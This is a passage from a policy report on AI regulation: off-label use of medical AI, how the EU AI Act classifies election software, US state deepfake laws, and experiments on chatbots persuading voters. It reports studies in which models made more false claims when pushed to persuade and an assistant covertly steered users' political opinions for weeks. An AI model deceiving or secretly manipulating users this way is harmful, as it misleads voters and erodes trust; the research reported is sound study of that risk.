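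The agency's later programme report recommends that makers treat intended purpose as a duty throughout a product's life and demonstrate it with example outputs and typical user journeys. It also suggests that the MHRA consider publishing each device's purpose alongside its registration. This would be an easy improvement, since nobody currently verifies the purpose statements of Class I devices when they enter the market.

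### Davis's proposals and the cost of strict limits

Davis proposes a separate FDA process for AI devices, in which American manufacturers would have to consider foreseeable off-label uses, their dangers and any tests of them before a device is sold. Manufacturers would include these findings in the user manual for hospitals and doctors. A binding rule, reviewed perhaps every five years, would also provide a basis for continuous monitoring. The FDA would work with the Federal Trade Commission on standards for making algorithms more transparent. State medical boards could require doctors to take courses on AI, and specialty boards could ask more of the doctors who use it most.

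The case for monitoring is good, but part of Davis's reasoning for it is weak. Davis suggests that a "black box" algorithm may unexpectedly change a device's intended use. But a model with fixed weights can be completely opaque without ever changing after release. Fixed models still need monitoring, because the patients and the doctors' habits change.

A more serious difficulty is that strict limits could deprive patients of useful care. Davis acknowledges that off-label use often benefits patients, but mainly answers complaints manufacturers would make about slow approval and lost innovation. Suppose doctors use a tool tested on adults for 1,000 children a year, and it leads to 30 earlier diagnoses and 10 unnecessary operations. A ban would prevent both. It would look sensible if the tool instead led to 10 earlier diagnoses and 30 unnecessary operations. Nobody can know which is true without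 records of the children's outcomes.

This objection is strong against a ban, but Davis doesn't propose one. Disclosure and training leave the decision with the doctor, although they could still reduce care indirectly if manufacturers delay products or doctors fear lawsuits. A manual that discusses off-label uses in detail could also read like an advertisement for them. A reasonable compromise would let doctors continue a promising off-label use if they record the results, and restrict it once those results show more harm than benefit.

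### General chatbots and the "not medical advice" notice

Nu is part of a service whose clinicians can step in. Someone who asks a general chatbot about a blood test, or talks to it every night about feeling hopeless, may have no clinician involved. Davis's remedies would hardly help this person, because they depend on training doctors and giving hospitals a manual.

The workshop participants saw that limits on regulated products could make this worse. If a medical app refuses a question, its user may simply ask a general chatbot that has no such limits. Suppose 1,000 people ask an app something outside its scope, and it would answer 5% of them wrongly, while a general chatbot would be wrong 10% of the time. Answering produces 50 wrong answers. Refusing produces fewer only if less than half of those people go on to ask the chatbot. (Some of the others will see a doctor, and some will do nothing,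 which can also be dangerous.)

The participants therefore strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. This would remove the incentive to switch, but the participants could not say exactly where wellness ends and medicine begins, which was also their problem with Nu. A blanket refusal would also block someone who only wants to understand a word in a doctor's letter. Some participants came from companies whose regulated products compete with general chatbots, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully but not to dismiss it.

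Emotional support raises the same boundary question, and Nu's four versions can help answer it. A chatbot that suggests a walk to someone who has had a bad day is giving general advice. If it remembers the user's mood for six weeks, that is close to monitoring. If it then tells the user that this looks like depression, it has arguably offered an indicative diagnosis. An assessor should therefore read whole conversation histories, because each message on its own might seem merely kind.

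Many products try to address this with a notice that their answers are not medical advice. In Britain such a notice has some legal relevance, because a product's purpose depends on its labelling, instructions and promotional material. But the model can still produce a diagnosis in the next sentence. The workshop participants treated disclaimers as meaningful when they discussed wording in the abstract, but judged mostly by what a product did once they saw concrete versions of it.

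American law also takes account of design and circumstances, not only the notice. One rule protects a firm that merely knows about off-label use, but only when the device is cleared, approved or exempt from review and the users are health care providers. The rule doesn't cover a general chatbot that patients consult directly. This doesn't make the chatbot a medical device, but its company's knowledge of how people use it could count as evidence of intent. Under the EU's draft guidelines, terms of service similarly carry little weight if the provider's own advertising contradicts them.

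The assessor should test what the chatbot does after it shows the notice. If it asks about further symptoms, compares blood results with last month's, names a condition and suggests a dose, it encourages the use that the notice disclaims. A warning that tells users to call an ambulance when they describe chest pain is more likely to help.

### Comparing the label, the evidence and the actual use

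An assessor can put what the label permits, what the tests covered and what people do side by side. For an imaginary note-taking tool in a clinic, the comparison might look like this:

| | Label | Evidence | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Drafting notes | Drafting notes | Drafting notes and suggesting diagnoses |
| Patients | Everyone | Adults who speak fluent English | Everyone, including children and people with interpreters |
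| Checking | A doctor reads every note | Testers read every note | Doctors skim the notes by mid-afternoon |

Only the first row contains off-label use in the ordinary sense. The clinic can block requests for diagnoses or assess them as a new use. In the second row, the clinic follows the label, but the label covers more than the tests support, so an assessor who checked only for departures from the label would miss the problem. The clinic should stop using the tool for children and interpreted consultations until it has test results for them. In the third row, the tool may make no more errors than advertised, but doctors catch fewer of them, as in the worse cases of the discharge-letter estimate. The clinic can detect this from review times only if it began recording them while doctors were still reading carefully.

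## Which uses of AI in election campaigns count as high-risk

The law classifies election software, like medical software, by its intended purpose. A party may use AI to plan rallies, write leaflets, choose who sees an advertisement and talk to undecided voters. The EU AI Act treats only some of these uses as high-risk.

Point 8(b) of Annex III covers AI systems intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or people's behaviour when they vote. It excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for campaign administration and logistics. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Recital 62*, the entry is meant to protect the right to vote from undue external interference, and to protect democracy and the rule of law.

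The European Commission's draft guidelines on Annex III (paragraphs 435 to 447) interpret point 8(b) as covering an AI system only if its provider intends it to influence an election or voting behaviour, and if people are directly exposed to its output.

### Intention and exposure

An AI system must be intended to influence voters, not just able to, to count as high-risk. The Commission excludes a social media feed that mixes political posts with other content because, although it may well change opinions, it was not designed to. General chatbots with sufficient safeguards are excluded for the same reason. As with other listed uses, advertising counts as evidence of intention, so an advertisement promising to "win over undecided voters" would outweigh a manual that calls the product an engagement tool.

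Voting behaviour includes whether people vote, whom they choose, and whether they cast a blank or invalid ballot. *Regulating Election Deepfakes* (Larkin, 2025) describes how, in January 2024, automated calls with a fake voice of President Biden urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. A system built to make such calls would be intended to influence voting behaviour even if the calls never mentioned a rival candidate.

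A charity's chatbot that urges everyone to vote, without favouring any party, is an awkward case. It is high-risk on a literal reading because it is intended to affect turnout. An election authority's chatbot that neutrally tells people where and when to vote is not high-risk.

A system can be classed as high-risk without evidence that it changed any votes. That makes sense for a classification made before release, but it also means the class doesn't depend on the size of the effect. A campaign chatbot that talks to 2,000 people and changes four votes is high-risk, while a general feed that reaches 10 million voters and accidentally changes the votes of 0.1% of them, or 10,000 people, is not.

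The deployer's identity doesn't matter either. Parties and candidates are the most likely deployers, but the same system is also high-risk if an advocacy group uses it. Newspapers are mostly not covered because they don't usually deploy systems for this purpose. That can change if a newspaper is run by a party or offers a voting advice application. These applications compare a voter's views with party or candidate positions and show the closest match. Local votes count as well as national and European ones.

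The tests for influence and direct exposure can give different results. The Commission's draft says that influencing an outcome can include redrawing constituency boundaries. But officials see the maps that the software proposes, while most voters encounter only the resulting boundaries. The draft doesn't explain whether this counts as direct exposure.

### Eight campaign uses

Applied to common campaign tasks, the draft gives these results:

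| Use | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting political ads | High-risk | The system aims to influence the voters who see the ads |
| Persuading voters through a chatbot | High-risk | Voters talk to a system meant to win their support |
| Voting advice application | High-risk, if it is an AI system | A personal recommendation can steer a voter towards a party |
| Scheduling rallies | Not high-risk | This is logistics |
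| Predicting who will donate | Not high-risk | The Commission treats this as campaign organisation |
| Drafting slogans | Not high-risk | The party reviews and delivers the text |
| Checking the tone of finished texts | Listed, but can be exempt | The system only improves work that people have completed |
| Counting ballots | Not high-risk | Mechanical tallying is not meant to influence anyone |

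A voting advice application that uses a fixed questionnaire and gives a party one point for each answer it shares with the voter is not an AI system, but one that infers the match from a conversation probably is. The classification depends on the technique, since both applications could recommend the same party to the same voter.

Donor prediction does not count as high-risk, but for a different reason than tone checking. The Commission places it outside point 8(b), so it needs no exemption under Article 6(3). It would not qualify for one, because predicting whether a named person will give money is profiling.

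Ballot counting can cause harm even though it is not classed as high-risk. If a scanner misreads 0.5% of 40,000 ballots, those 200 errors could decide a local election.

### One language model in three uses

If a party's staff ask a licensed language model for 20 campaign slogans, choose one and print it on posters, that use is not high-risk.

A speechwriter might give a finished speech to an AI model, which flags a sentence that conflicts with the manifesto and suggests a gentler wording. The Commission accepts that one could call this an attempt to influence the election, but the provider can claim the exemption for improving completed work.

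In May the party puts the model on its website as a chatbot, with instructions to discuss rents with visitors and win their support. This use is high-risk. The party, or the agency that built the chatbot, would probably take on the provider's duties because it gave a general model this purpose. Visitors must also be told that they are dealing with an AI system.

The same sentence about rents could appear in all three uses. In January and March, staff read it before deciding whether voters see it. In May, the model writes directly to voters and can respond to each person's objections without anyone at the party knowing what it wrote.

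Under the draft, the provider of a tone checker must document its exemption and register the system, but the provider of a slogan-writing tool need not. This is a little strange, because the slogan-writing tool has more influence on what voters read. The Commission says drafting tools are not intended to influence the outcome of an election, which is hard to believe of a tool for writing political slogans. A better explanation is that people are not directly exposed to the tool's output, but that would also take the tone checker out of point 8(b).

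### When drafted text goes to millions

The slogan example depends on the party, not the system, reviewing and delivering the text. If staff edit one AI-drafted letter and send it to a million voters, the drafting tool is still not high-risk. If the system writes a different letter to each voter and sends them all itself, voters are directly exposed to its output, so the use is high-risk.

The hard case lies between these. Suppose the system writes a million different letters, staff approve them in batches, and a separate program mails them. Formally, the party has reviewed and delivered the text. But reading each letter for ten seconds would take about 2,800 hours, or almost 350 eight-hour days, so voters would be the first people to read most of them.

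Two of the Commission's general principles suggest that this is high-risk. Human involvement does not change what a system is for, and components set up together for a listed use count as one system. A provider could reply that the law requires *direct* exposure, and that voters see the model's output only after the party decides to send it. That reply is convincing for the single edited letter but weak for the million letters. An assessor could reasonably ask whether someone reads each message before it goes to a voter.

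### When voter analysis feeds targeting

The Commission excludes from the high-risk category systems that polling agencies use to inform the public objectively and systems that universities use to model voting for research. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of pro-democracy organisations, thinks this exclusion needs more nuance. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (3 September 2026) says the same analysis is often a direct input to microtargeting, the tailoring of political messages to small groups. It calls such tools "Cambridge Analytica-style" systems, after the consultancy that built voter profiles from Facebook data. EPD would classify them by whether their output feeds directly into attempts to influence voters, regardless of the analytical technique.

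Take a model that scores 500,000 voters on how likely they are to change their minds about housing:

- A university publishes the average score for each age group. This is research and falls outside the class.
- A firm sells a single product that calculates the scores and uses them to place ads. The combined system is high-risk.
- A firm sells the scores as a spreadsheet, which the party uploads to another company's ad system. The ad system is high-risk, but the scoring model may not be, because only campaign staff see its output.

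The spreadsheet can influence voters just as much as the combined product, so EPD has found a real gap. But its proposed test is harder to apply than it looks, because a great deal of campaign work feeds into something voters see. This includes choosing which topics to focus on, which the Commission expressly excludes. The Act also excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, and guidelines can interpret that exclusion but can't remove it. One workable compromise would be to check whether the output singles out individual voters for persuasion. A list of names and scores would count as high-risk, but an average by age group would not. Scoring individual voters is profiling, so the provider couldn't claim an exemption.

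### EPD's other objections and the Commission's reasoning

EPD had previously criticised the AI Act for relying on intention, which it thought made the entry so narrow that it hardly covered even microtargeting. It now welcomes the draft as a step forward and says its scope is much broader than it had expected. It still wants a clearer rule for general-purpose chatbots and a separate category for recommender systems tuned to promote or suppress electoral content.

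The main weakness of an intention test is that companies can hide their intentions. A platform owner who quietly tunes its recommender to boost one party will not mention this in its marketing, so an authority would need internal documents or systematic tests of the feed to establish the purpose. The test works much better on a vendor that openly sells persuasion.

EPD also asks the Commission to state that some uses are not high-risk, including detecting cyberattacks on election systems and maintaining lists of eligible voters. It acknowledges that errors in those lists could indirectly affect who takes part. If a tool wrongly removed 0.1% of five million voters, 5,000 people could be turned away. An election authority should therefore estimate this harm regardless of how the law classifies the tool.

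The Commission does not go further because political influence is a legitimate part of elections, provided it complies with the law. Canvassers also try to change votes. The high-risk class is meant to make the systems used for persuasion safe and trustworthy, not to discourage persuasion itself. The Commission leaves manipulation and foreign interference mainly to other laws. This is consistent, but it means that point 8(b) mostly burdens campaigns that are willing to follow rules, and the high-risk duties don't apply even to them until December 2027.

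### What other EU laws cover

Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on political advertising, which the European Union adopted in March 2024, provides much of the protection that already applies. According to the European Commission, it has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers political ads whether or not they involve AI. Ads must carry a label and show who paid, how much, and which audience the sponsor targeted.

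The definition of political advertising includes preparing and sending messages on behalf of a party, even when the party does the work itself. The million letters would therefore normally count as political advertising, regardless of how the drafting tool is classified.

The regulation is strictest about online targeting. A campaign may use personal data to target ads only if:

- whoever controls the data collected them from the person concerned
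- that person explicitly consented to their use for political advertising
- the targeting involves no profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions

Political advertising may not target anyone known to be at least a year below voting age. Whoever controls the targeting must disclose whether AI selected the audience, assess the risks to fundamental rights each year, and publish the results. In the three months before a vote, only sponsors with specified ties to the EU may buy advertising services related to that vote.

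These rules close much of the gap that EPD identified. A party could not lawfully upload a spreadsheet of scores based on bought data to target online ads. It could still use the scores to decide which doors to knock on, because the targeting rules cover only online advertising. General data protection law would apply to that use.

As a side effect of the regulation, Meta stopped carrying political, electoral and social issue ads in the EU four days before the rules took full effect. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), the company blamed "unworkable requirements". Google left the market too, according to *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026), an analysis by Who Targets Me, a group that monitors online campaigning. The group argues that this hurt Germany's centrist parties most, because the far-right AfD had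 accounted for only 2.75% of political ad spending on the major platforms before the 2025 federal election. It also argues that the loss of ads probably helped shape the 2026 result in the state of Saxony-Anhalt. This second claim is much less certain than the first, because the spending figures show who relied on ads but not how many votes the ads had won. The European Commission scheduled a meeting with stakeholders for 4 November 2026 to review early experience with the regulation, according to its *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation*.

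The Digital Services Act covers the ordinary social media feeds that fall outside point 8(b). It requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections. This duty doesn't depend on intention, so it can cover a feed that shifts 10,000 votes by accident.

### American state laws on deepfakes

American states mostly regulate the message rather than the AI system, focusing on political deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, audio or video of things that never happened. Congress has set no national standard for them. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) cites an August count of 29 states with political deepfake laws in effect and two more, California and Hawaii, whose laws the courts had permanently blocked.

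Most of the states require a disclaimer, but MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* lists Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas as banning deceptive deepfakes even with one. Many laws apply only in the 90 days before an election, and Texas's only in the last 30. Most laws exempt obvious satire, which would presumably protect the AI-made videos in the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake election advertising laws vary state by state* that show Spencer Pratt saving Los Angeles as Batman.

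The two approaches catch largely different things:

| Example | Point 8(b) of the EU AI Act | Typical state deepfake law |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot persuades voters with true statements | High-risk | Not covered |
| AI chooses which voters see a genuine video | High-risk | Not covered |
| Someone uses a general video tool to fake a candidate's confession | Tool probably not high-risk | Disclaimer or ban |

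Minnesota's deepfake ban and the AI Act depend on different people's intentions. WashU Law's *Political Media* describes the ban as covering unauthorised deepfakes of candidates that someone circulates to injure the candidate or influence the election, so a prosecutor looks at the sender's intention after the message exists. Classification under the AI Act depends on the intention of the provider, who must classify the system before anyone uses it to send a message.

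States that regulate campaign messages come into conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Montana's law required disclaimers on negative ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal judge, Susan Watters, stopped state officials from enforcing the law against the former legislator Dan Bartel and a political committee whose advertising he coordinates. The committee had feared prosecution over AI-generated ads it planned for that autumn's legislative races. The order protects only Bartel and the committee, but other states have reason to worry that even rules that stop short of a ban may not survive in court.

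## How far AI persuasion can move votes

To estimate the harm from a campaign chatbot, an assessor needs to know how many votes it could change, and can't learn this from its legal class. In experiments, a single conversation of less than ten minutes typically moves people's political views by a few points, and sometimes by 20 or more. Few voters have such a conversation outside experiments, so the likely effect on an election is much smaller.

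### Chatbots that argued for candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested chatbots during real campaigns. In the American experiment, 2,306 citizens stated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then chatted with a bot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers instructed the bot to be respectful and fact-based, and participants knew that it would try to persuade them.

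A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, puts the 3.9-point shift at about four times the effect of ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points before the 2025 elections.

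Americans probably moved less because most had already made up their minds about Trump and Harris. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the effect again reached double digits in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. An assessor should therefore expect more scope for persuasion in a referendum on an unfamiliar question than in a presidential race.

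A one-point shift on the scale does not mean a one-percentage-point shift in the vote, since a Trump supporter whose warmth towards Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 still votes for Trump. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the bots seldom moved people enough to change how they planned to vote. David Rand, a senior author, said that about one in 25 people in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland reported changing their voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. These figures may overstate the chatbots' effect, since some people might have changed their minds without one.

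### What made the models persuasive

A larger British project, published in *Science* the same day, looked for the causes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The main gains were:

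| Change | Extra points of persuasion |
|---|---|
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
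| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

The system wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Meta's open-weight Llama from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A campaign that a commercial provider has banned could therefore build a competitive persuasion system on its own computers.

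Checkable claims persuaded people more than psychological techniques did. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion, while telling the AI to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to persuade.

Tailoring arguments to each participant helped surprisingly little. No method added more than one point, even when the model knew the participant's age, gender, party and reasons for their opinion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one, or for interactive messages. The finding on interactive messages conflicts with the British result, although its smaller experiment could easily have missed a difference of three points. Both projects tested tailored wording, but campaigns also use targeting to choose whom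 to contact. Finding the undecided voters in a district could help much more than rewording a message for each of them.

Greater persuasion came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to argue with facts. Rand suspects that a model pushed to supply more facts runs out of true ones. In the candidate experiments, bots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning candidates in all three countries.

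Hackenburg and Tappin's team estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move people 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed 26.5 points. It would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in an average condition. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

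The false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Another kind of training, in which models imitated successful conversations, made them more accurate and about equally persuasive. A provider could probably make a campaign chatbot more truthful without making it much less persuasive.

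Much of the effect fades. In the British project, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the American candidate experiment, about a third remained.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

Two follow-ups in 2026 tested how AI compares with skilled people and whether it can change what people do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues and win people over. In text chats, AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for a children's charity.

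The AI's advantage came from its faster and longer replies. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it lost its lead over debaters who had trained against it. The original lead may therefore overstate what AI adds to a text-message campaign, where voters are unlikely to read 300 words at a time.

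A change of opinion may not lead to action, but conversations with AI have led some people to sign a petition. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to discuss a real petition with an AI model. Participants could then sign it on a separate website with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

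The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second study, using facts about the issue to argue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and increased signing mainly among people who already did. If voting works similarly, a campaign may gain more by using AI to get its own supporters to the polls than by trying to convert its opponents. The finding may not carry over to voting, however, because voting can take an afternoon, while signing a petition takes a minute.

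### Why campaigns would achieve less

The experiments avoided a campaign's hardest problem, getting people to talk to the chatbot, by paying them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried recruiting people through ads on Meta's platforms. Of the 8,253 users who saw an ad offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot, 73 (0.9%) sent it at least two messages. Users who talk to a political chatbot without payment may be those who care most about politics and are hardest to persuade.

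Chen and colleagues first ran two survey experiments with more than 10,000 Americans and found that chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign ads. In the first experiment, both raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. The team then estimated that changing one vote would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with a video ad.

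The assumptions behind this cost comparison heavily favour the chatbot. Chen and colleagues assumed that all of the chatbot's effect in the survey would persist in real life, but only 1% of the video's. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts, whose median was 14%. At 14%, the video ad would cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, partly because the people they recruited through Meta engaged less than the paid survey participants.

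In the candidate experiments, each participant heard one bot arguing for one side, but a voter in a real campaign also sees the other side's ads, reads the news and talks to relatives. If two rival parties ran equally persuasive chatbots and reached the same number of voters, their effects on the result would roughly cancel out, even if each chatbot changed many individual minds. Suspicion of bias lowers the effect further, and voters will almost certainly suspect a party's own chatbot. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue against people's economic misconceptions and found it less persuasive when people believed it was politically biased.

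Field experiments on ordinary campaigning suggest how large the gap may be between persuasion in a study and persuasion in a real campaign. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, citing *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, in which Kalla and Broockman (2018) analysed 49 field experiments. The effect of a chatbot that changes one voting intention in 25 looks much larger, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the chatbot was tested on people who had agreed to a conversation.

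### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Survey experiments could also understate the danger. They test one conversation with an unfamiliar bot, while people use the same assistant for months and may come to trust it. A company that wanted to influence its users could steer thousands of ordinary conversations without anyone clicking on a political ad.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own assistant to test this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them four weeks to get used to it. In August 2026 they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's opinion of a universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups had a normal assistant, and one of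 them also had a single, openly persuasive chat at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the single open chat moved them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, hidden persuasion would have changed its support by about 1 percentage point and the open chat by 21. The 95% confidence interval for hidden persuasion runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so its true effect on votes could be zero.

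The assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did hear the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument, and the assistant devoted only about 54 words to basic income in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

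Users also rated the steered assistant as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people per conversation but lose users or attract investigators.

The experiment is the best evidence so far on hidden steering, though it tested a restrained version of it. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a determined company could also train the model to persuade. On the other hand, they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views. Velez and colleagues would expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

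### How campaigns used AI from 2024 to 2026

In the 2024 American elections, the best-known uses of AI were isolated stunts, such as the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimated that campaigns spent only about $50,000 on ads made or enhanced with AI. For the 2026 midterms, the project's figure was more than $137 million by October, according to Shuham (2026), *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that the total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 level and that 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans.

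Many of the ads showed things that had never happened. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that some placed Democratic candidates beside polarising figures such as Hillary Clinton. Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) lists examples showing defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card. The Wesleyan project counted more than 220 ads with AI-generated material by mid-October, and most did not disclose the material's source to voters, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026).

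Democrats mostly avoided such ads and campaigned against them. In one ad, James Talarico, the party's Senate candidate in Texas, walked past televisions playing the AI attacks on him and denied their claims one by one. Another carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI."

Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and he won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, concludes that the ads failed to sway voters. That conclusion fits the small effects of ordinary advertising, but an election result can't establish it. Without the attacks, a candidate who won by five points might have won by six, or by four if the attacks backfired. Republicans also lost across the country that year, for reasons that had little to do with how the ads were made. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show the ads in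 some randomly chosen areas and not in others.

The spending figures measure the money spent on promoting the ads, so they indicate how often people saw AI-made material, not how much AI improved it. Viewers can't argue with a video or ask it a question, so a sensible estimate of its effect starts from the usual effect of advertising, which is below one point, rather than the 10 or 20 points from chatbot experiments.

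Beyond ads, campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters. Ad targeting may also become more precise. Javaid reports in *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026) that the data AI companies gathered during the midterms will help direct future ads at "hyper-specific audiences". The experiments give little reason to fear personalized wording in such ads, but they didn't test how much a campaign gains by reaching the right people.

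Trust could suffer even if no votes change. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reports that experts interviewed before the midterms worried that voters would start to doubt real footage as well as believe fakes. A politician caught on a genuine recording could then dismiss it as AI. This effect is plausible but has not yet been measured. Researchers could measure it by showing people authentic clips before and after a campaign and recording how many they reject as fake. A rise from 10% to 20% would be a serious loss of trust.

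### An estimate for a close race

An assessor can combine these findings as in the estimate for discharge letters. Suppose a million people vote in a race that one candidate would otherwise win by 5,000 votes, or half a percentage point. The losing candidate's campaign advertises a persuasive chatbot. The number of voters it wins over is *R* × *e* × *m* × *k*, where *R* is the number of voters the ad reaches, *e* is the share of them who have a real conversation with it, *m* is the share of those who change their vote, and *k* is the share of those changes that last until election day.

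Suppose the ad reaches 500,000 voters. About 1% of them chat, as in the Meta trial, and 4% of those change their voting intention, as in the American candidate experiment. If a third of the changes last, the campaign gains 500,000 × 0.01 × 0.04 × ⅓ ≈ 67 voters. Each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so the lead shrinks by about 133 votes, from 5,000 to 4,867.

This is a high estimate for the chatbot, because it assumes that every change favours the campaign and that the rival doesn't respond. For comparison, a video ad would win 250 of the same 500,000 voters if it had the lasting effect of 0.05 percentage points that Chen and colleagues give as a deliberately low estimate.

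Varying one input at a time shows which matters most:

| Input | Low | Central | High | Voters won over, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters reached | 250,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 33 to 133 |
| Share who chat | 0.2% | 1% | 20% | 13 to 1,333 |
| Share of those who change their vote | 1% | 4% | 10% | 17 to 167 |
| Share of changes that last | 10% | 33% | 100% | 20 to 200 |

The share of reached voters who chat with the chatbot adds the most uncertainty to the result. Doubling any input doubles the result, but this share varies a hundredfold between its low and high values, while the other inputs vary tenfold at most. The 20% figure is a guess at how many might chat if the chatbot were built into a messaging app that voters already used every day. With the other inputs at their central values, about 37.5% of the voters reached would have to chat for the campaign to overturn the lead.

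A combination of changes could change an election result sooner. If 20% of the voters reached had a conversation in the last days of the campaign, nearly all of the effect would last until the vote, and the chatbot would win over 4,000 voters, turning a 5,000-vote defeat into a 3,000-vote victory. An assessor should therefore watch for new ways of getting voters to talk to the system, and for heavy use just before the vote, more than for a slightly more persuasive model. The central estimate would be enough to change the result of a local election decided by 50 votes.

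Hidden steering by a popular assistant needs a separate calculation because nobody has to click on an ad. Suppose 500,000 of the million voters use the same assistant, and it moves them by the 1 percentage point that Velez and colleagues estimated for a ballot on basic income. That would switch 5,000 voters and change the margin by 10,000 votes. The effect per person is a small fraction of an open chat's, but it applies to every user instead of 1% of them. The estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval that runs from 8,000 voters lost to 18,500 gained. If the effect in a hard-fought election were a tenth as large, the assistant would win over 500 voters, still more than the campaign's own chatbot would.

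### Keeping deception apart from lawful persuasion

These totals measure changed votes, not harm. If 67 people change their vote because a chatbot told them something true about rents, the campaign has done its job. A false claim would harm everyone who believed it, including people who still voted as they had planned.

In the same example, the campaign's chatbot has 5,000 conversations. At the average rate in the British experiments, it would make about 4,500 false claims, or about 33,000 with the most persuasive settings. A provider can reduce that number without giving up persuasion, for instance by limiting the chatbot to claims that staff have checked. Even then, the chatbot could mislead people with true statements by leaving out important facts.

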